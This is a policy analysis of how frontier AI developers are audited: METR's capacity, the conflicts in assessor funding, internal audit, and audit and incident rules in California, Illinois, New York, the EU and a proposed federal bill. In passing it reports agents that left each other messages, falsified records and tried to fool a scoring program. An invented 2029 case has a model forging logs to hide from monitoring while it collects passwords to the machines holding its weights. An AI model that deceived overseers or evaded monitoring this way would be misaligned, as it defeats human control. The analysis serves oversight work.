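Money is no longer the main obstacle for METR. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider the organisation lacked talent rather than funds. METR had about 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that top salary, $71 million would pay 50 employees for almost three years. But researchers who could do this work can also work for a developer, which can offer shares and a closer view of the newest models.

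From January to early November 2026, METR published at least 11 assessments of developers, counting its three larger reports and the reviews and tests in its *Updates*. Seven concerned only Anthropic and three only OpenAI. Google and Meta appeared only in the joint Frontier Risk Report, and xAI appeared in none. Companies that cooperate get the most scrutiny, perhaps because METR can assess only those that let it in, and a larger METR would not fix that.

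The work also takes time. Three METR reviews of sections of Anthropic's February and August risk reports came out at least 50, 66 and 69 days after the reports they covered. A bigger team might have read faster, although some of that time may have been spent on redactions.

A small organisation must also protect the secrets it sees. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But each assessor that holds confidential material is another target for thieves, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about which ones they let in.

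Commercial assessors are growing quickly. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But it builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, and people who can do that can't necessarily judge whether a model is deceiving its developer. Accenture can supply far more people, but it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in companies. Government assessors have their own staffing problems. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that the head of CAISI had resigned after three months.

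### When the audited company pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it said when it announced the arrangement that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It said it was paying directly because the work was urgent. The announcement came within a week of Amodei's essay, whereas the one about METR took 33 days.

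Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Its example is Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from the company in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron is an extreme case and can't show how often this happens, but Accenture's second business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict, because a harsh safety report could hurt sales of the tools that another part of Accenture promotes.

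A simple calculation shows what each reform would have to change. Suppose an assessor cares only about money. It will soften a finding if

d × V > q × R.

Here V is the value of future work from the developer, and d is how much an honest unfavourable report lowers the chance of getting that work. The probability that somebody exposes a softened finding is q, and R is the assessor's loss if that happens.

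With invented numbers, let V be $5 million, d 40%, q 5% and R $20 million. Honesty then costs the assessor $2 million in expected business, and softening costs it only $1 million. Changing any one of three numbers reverses the result:

- If somebody other than the developer chooses the assessor and d falls to 5%, honesty costs only $250,000.
- If the assessor has to hand over to another one soon and V falls to $2 million, honesty costs $800,000.
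- If an overseer checks its work and q rises to 15%, softening costs $3 million.

Real assessors also care about their reputation and the truth, so they will often be honest even when the formula predicts dishonesty. The formula also applies to unpaid assessors if V stands for the value of future access. Changing METR's funders would therefore do little to reduce its dependence on Anthropic for access.

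### Other ways to pay and supervise

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so even $10 million would pay for several. But a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending of its own, so it would contribute little. A levy on total spending on computing power would be harder to avoid.

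An independent non-profit would run the fund and set conditions for assessors, such as a record of relevant work and good security. The fund could start from the Frontier Model Forum's existing safety fund, which an outside institute managed at first. Assessors would rotate after a set period, as the auditors of listed British companies must, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

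Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A non-profit would supervise the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The new body's standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, makes a similar case for government licences. He told CNBC that assessors who depend on developers for revenue could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff".

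Independence and speed do not always go together:

| Arrangement | Dependence it reduces | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | The developer can't stop paying an assessor it dislikes | Faster if the fund has money ready when an incident happens; slower if assessors must apply for each job |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't pick a lenient assessor | Faster with a list of vetted assessors and standard terms |
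| Public funding | Assessors need no money from developers, though they may come to depend on the government | Slow to set up; fast once permanent teams exist |
| Overseer of auditors | Softened findings are more likely to come to light | Slower if it checks every report before publication; little effect if it checks samples afterwards |
| Rotation | No assessor relies on one developer for long | Slower at each change, because the new team must learn the systems |
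| Cooling-off periods | Assessors have less reason to please a future employer | Slower if they make scarce experts harder to hire |

Most of the time that could be saved is before an assessment starts. Anthropic reached its agreement with METR 33 days after its chief executive's pledge, and OpenAI reached agreements with its four assessors 65 days after its chief executive's pledge. A standing fund with standard contracts could save much of that time. None of the payment models shortens the wait for publication, which was 72 days for the monitoring pilot at OpenAI. An overseer could shorten it by giving developers a deadline for redactions, such as 14 days, after which the assessor could publish everything that would not help an attacker.

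Cooling-off periods need the most care, because a two-year ban on joining a developer would make an assessor's job less attractive when METR can't find enough people. A shorter ban that covered only the company a person had assessed would remove the most direct conflict and deter fewer candidates. Developers could also lend experts to assessors reviewing a competitor, though both companies would worry about their secrets.

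### What an internal auditor can do

A developer can also check itself with an internal audit function, a team that reports to the board and is separate from the managers whose work it examines. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) looks at how one could work at a frontier developer. An internal chief auditor would propose a plan of reviews based on the largest risks, and the board would approve it. The auditor could use the company's own staff, outside specialists or both.

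The reviews would cover three layers. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who may overrule a safety decision, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any existing assurance at frontier developers covered the company's governance as a whole. They also cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so about three releases would come out between annual audits. Governance could still be audited annually, but models would need reviews timed to their releases.

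An internal audit might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. One OpenAI team knew in May that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know in early July. An auditor who traced a few past alerts from the first engineer to the final decision might have found that gap. For this work, wide access and knowledge of the company matter more than being an outsider. Internal auditors can also do it all year without a new contract or a dispute over redactions.

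Internal auditors are less independent, however, because the company employs them. Reporting to the board protects them from a manager who wants a launch to go ahead, but not from a board that wants the same thing. Their reports normally stay inside the company, so even excellent internal auditing would not inform regulators or insurers any sooner. Gomez and colleagues see internal audit as a complement to external evaluations. Outside assessors could save time by building on the internal auditors' work, as long as they repeated enough of it to know whether they could trust the rest.

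## What do laws and voluntary agreements require, and how often?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to allow outside audits. The first such requirement takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028. The European Union already expects outside tests of the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. Some of the other measures require developers to report on themselves, and some regulate the auditors. The rest are still proposals or promises.

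### The instruments side by side

The first of three state laws was SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as one regulatory template. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

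Illinois added an annual outside audit requirement that the other two states lack, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate qualified "independent verification organizations", but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors.

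In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits each signatory to having independent external evaluators test its models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because so few assessors are available, the second exception could matter a lot.

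The table also includes the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, which contains two separate checks.

| Instrument | Applies to | What the check covers, and who does it | How often | Who sees the result | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Risk from internal use, assessed by the developer | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State emergency office, in confidence | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
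| New York RAISE Act (signed) | Much as in California | Developer's own framework and reports; no outside audit | No audit interval | State regulator; public for published documents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's framework section, by an independent auditor | Yearly | Public and state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
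| California SB 813 (signed) | Auditors who want state designation | Their competence and independence, by a state agency | Yearly report from each auditor | Agency and legislature | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (signed) | Anyone selling certain AI audits | Auditors' registration and conduct, by the same agency | Yearly fee; investigations after complaints | Public register | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
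| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Severe risks, by the developer and external evaluators | Before a model goes on the market; reports on the top models updated at least every 6 months | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (proposed) | Over 3 years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own framework, by an independent auditor | Yearly | Public and government | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
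| FRONTIER Act, risk assessment (proposed) | Over 3 years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Whether risk mitigation is acceptable, by a licensed assessor | At least every 6 months | Government, unredacted on request; public, redacted | Same | One year after the first assessor with spare capacity gets a licence |
| White House Accord (signed) | Six companies | Safety controls, by an external auditor or evaluator | No interval reported | No rule reported | None | 29 September 2026 |

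The Illinois fine is so low that a developer could skip its first audit and pay no more than an AAL-2 audit would probably have cost. Skipping the audit would also badly damage the developer's reputation, which is probably the stronger deterrent. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so an audit a month late could cost $30 million.

Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California opens its register, and SB 315 creates no licensing body of its own. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". It is therefore unclear whether Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

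### Compliance or acceptable risk?

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its published framework, or judge whether the remaining danger is small enough. Checking compliance requires records, interviews and some tests. Judging the danger also requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is and a view on how much risk the public should bear.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model only after three senior employees have reviewed the test results and found the safeguards adequate. The auditor finds three signatures for every model, so the company passes. One of the models may still help an amateur make a dangerous virus if the reviewers were wrong. Another company with a harmless model may fail because a signature is missing.

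Section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The section mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, security and internal use. The section sets no maximum level of risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly calls the change a move towards independent verification, but the auditor mostly verifies whether the company has kept its own promises.

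The audit can still address the danger itself, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section therefore has a reason to compare public claims with internal evidence. METR made such a comparison and found that Anthropic's public risk report omitted a doubt stated in the private version. But SB 315 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic could probably rely on that exception in a case like this.

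The duty to follow one's own framework also gives developers a reason to promise little. Under SB 315, Illinois can fine a company that breaks its framework, so a precise threshold carries more legal risk than a vague one. Google DeepMind and xAI had removed numbers from their frameworks before the law existed. SB 315 does not forbid such changes, but it makes them easier to spot by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

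Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes a related criticism of the similar annual audit in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law. That audit would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. The criticism applies less to SB 315, whose auditors get the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act and so could at least notice a redaction that hides something important.

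The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of check. Its larger companies would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this by comparing a model's benefits with its risks. In simplified form, the mitigation is acceptable if

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm it would do.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $5 billion. The safeguard would clearly be worth its cost, but the model passes without it, and the definition gives the assessor no ground to insist on it. The test also weighs benefits to some people against harms that may fall on others. Regulators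 could fix some of these problems, since the bill lets them set minimum requirements for assessments.

The estimates are also imprecise. If the true chance in this example were 6%, the model should fail, and no existing method can reliably distinguish 2% from 6%. A risk judgment therefore addresses a more important question than a compliance audit does, but with much weaker tools. That is a reason to publish the assumptions behind the judgment, but not to audit only compliance, because a developer that releases a model has made a risk judgment anyway.

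The bill gives assessors an unusual incentive to report problems. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Licensed assessors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an honest mistake could lose them their licence but not bankrupt them.

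### What can happen between reviews

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines in these laws. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York's deadline is also 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California, Illinois and the bill require a report to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours. The EU Code's deadlines range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

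These time limits start only when the developer notices something, which took OpenAI at least 44 days in the case of the Australian Medicare portal.

The definitions of a critical safety incident are a bigger weakness. In California and Illinois, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

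The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, so to fall under SB 53 it would probably have to fit the clause on deception. The agents did falsify some records, and the test they were taking measured hacking, not deceit. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that the forged records were small trials. The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well. So the best-known incidents of 2026 may not have been reportable under SB 53, the only American frontier law then in force. The FRONTIER Act drops SB 53's injury requirement for both loss of control and access to weights, and would very likely cover the Hugging Face attack.

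California and Illinois also require developers to send a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, though developers can propose a slower schedule. A developer that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send.

Of the laws in force, the EU's gives an authority the most power to investigate without waiting for the company. The Commission can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. It can then require safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert about a specific risk, but the panel first has to learn of the risk. The rules are also built around models on the EU market, so they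 are poorly suited to a research prototype that only a few employees use.

SB 315 gives the state no comparable power to inspect. The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, and any copy it requests is also redacted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. The licensed assessor would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This resembles the expiring audit findings that Brundage and colleagues propose.

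Employees can alert the authorities at any time, regardless of when audits take place. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report on the investigation, which Illinois requires every month. In California, protected employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

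These provisions protect employees who report concerns to certain listed recipients, but the list leaves out outside assessors. An engineer who takes a concern to METR without permission may therefore lack the protection they would have in going to the state's attorney general. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this is an obvious gap, and legislators could close it by adding auditors and licensed assessors to the list.

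### One incident under two regimes

This invented example assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as drafted and that licensed assessors are at work by 2029. On 5 March 2029, a model that a large developer uses only internally starts forging log entries to keep the monitoring system from detecting that it is collecting passwords to the computers that store its weights. An engineer sees gaps in the logs on 12 March. By the morning of 16 March, the company has enough evidence to believe that this is a critical safety incident. Nobody is hurt, but the deception is clear and happened outside any test.

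In Illinois, the company's last audit report arrived on 1 March 2029, and the next is due a year later. Under the federal bill, the last assessment report is dated 15 January, and on 26 March the assessor concludes that its favourable finding no longer holds.

| Step | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the incident | By 19 March 2029 | By 19 March 2029 |
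| Assessor alerts the government to an imminent catastrophe, if it finds one | No such duty | By 29 March |
| Independent report on the changed risk | None until the next audit | By 2 April, to the government and developer at the same time |
| Developer tells the assessor what it will do | No deadline | By 9 April |
| Assessor judges whether that is enough | No such duty | By 16 April |
| Developer sends its response and the assessor's opinion to the government | No such duty | By 23 April |
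| Next regular outside report | 1 March 2030 | By 15 July 2029 |
| Publication of that report, with redactions | By 31 March 2030 | By 14 August 2029 |

The federal government and Illinois would hear of the incident on the same day. Under the federal bill, the government would receive an outsider's judgment 17 days after the developer recognised the incident, while Illinois would have only the developer's own account for almost a year. California's deadline for the first report would be 31 March, if the incident counts as discovered on 16 March.

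The public would wait about five months under the bill and a little over a year in Illinois. The Illinois audit might include little about the incident, because it covers compliance with Section 10 and the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. The auditor would consider the incident only when assessing the company's framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to such events. Illinois also exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests and publishes only anonymous totals, once a year.

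Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development or internal use if the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. No American state law in the table grants this power.

### Is once a year enough?

A fixed annual audit has several advantages. Readers can compare companies over periods of the same length, and compare each company with its own previous year. Auditors can plan their staffing and the company can collect its records in advance, which lowers the cost of the audit. A yearly audit is also often enough for governance, which changes slowly.

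The shortage of qualified people is a better reason than cost not to require four full audits a year. Four AAL-2 audits might cost $4 million or somewhat more, which is less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 315 covers.

The main argument against purely annual audits is that models change too fast. At the recent pace, time horizons could grow eightfold between two audits. A company that knows the audit date can also tidy up beforehand. And if reports arrive once a year and the developer takes the full 30 days to publish them, the public learns of a problem, on average, seven months after it arises, assuming it is equally likely to arise on any day. With reports every six months, the average wait is four months.

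SB 315 could be slower than that. The developer must retain an auditor each year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A legislature that wanted to keep the annual audit could add a deadline and require a short extra review after a serious incident or a major new model. This would preserve comparability and require far fewer people than quarterly audits.

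### Voluntary or mandatory?

Voluntary arrangements have been much faster to set up than audits required by law. METR had access to Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and the audits it requires start almost 18 months later. Lawmakers had moved their start date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

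Voluntary assessments have also gone deeper. METR reviews whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are sound, which SB 315 does not require of an auditor. A company may show more to an assessor it trusts than to one whose report goes to a prosecutor. Assessment methods are new, and a statute could lock in a poor one for years. Khan points out that there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or the automation of AI research, although OpenAI's proposal relies on such measurements.

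However, a voluntary system covers only companies that agree to take part. None of METR's assessments from January to early November 2026 covered xAI. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement after a bad report, and one that agrees to be assessed may lose time to a rival that does not. The White House Accord covers more companies, but nobody can enforce it. A legal duty addresses all of these problems, so the case for requiring some outside assessment is strong, even if the first version of the requirement covers too little.

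The risk is that developers will do only what the law requires. SB 315 permits a developer to meet the Illinois requirement with a cheap compliance auditor and drop a more thorough voluntary review. Customers and insurers might object, but there is no evidence so far that they would.

California's SB 813 gives careful companies some legal benefit from an audit without requiring one. In a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have separated minimum compliance standards from more advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not contain that distinction.

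Developers disagree about how much power a compulsory check should carry. Under OpenAI's proposal, as Khan reads it, a federal body would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline, so an understaffed evaluator would cause little delay. A week later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Khan also questions whether private assessors are the right choice, because with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

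A federal law could also weaken oversight at first. OpenAI wants it to replace the state laws, and Khan warns that Congress might override those laws years before the federal methods and assessors exist. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines show how long the gap could be. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first assessor with spare capacity got its licence on 1 October 2027, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire an assessor, and the first report might not arrive until spring 2029.

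SB 315 handles the change better by letting Illinois recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, including on independent audits. A developer that follows the recognised rules then counts as complying with the state's. The Illinois audit remains in place until such federal rules exist.
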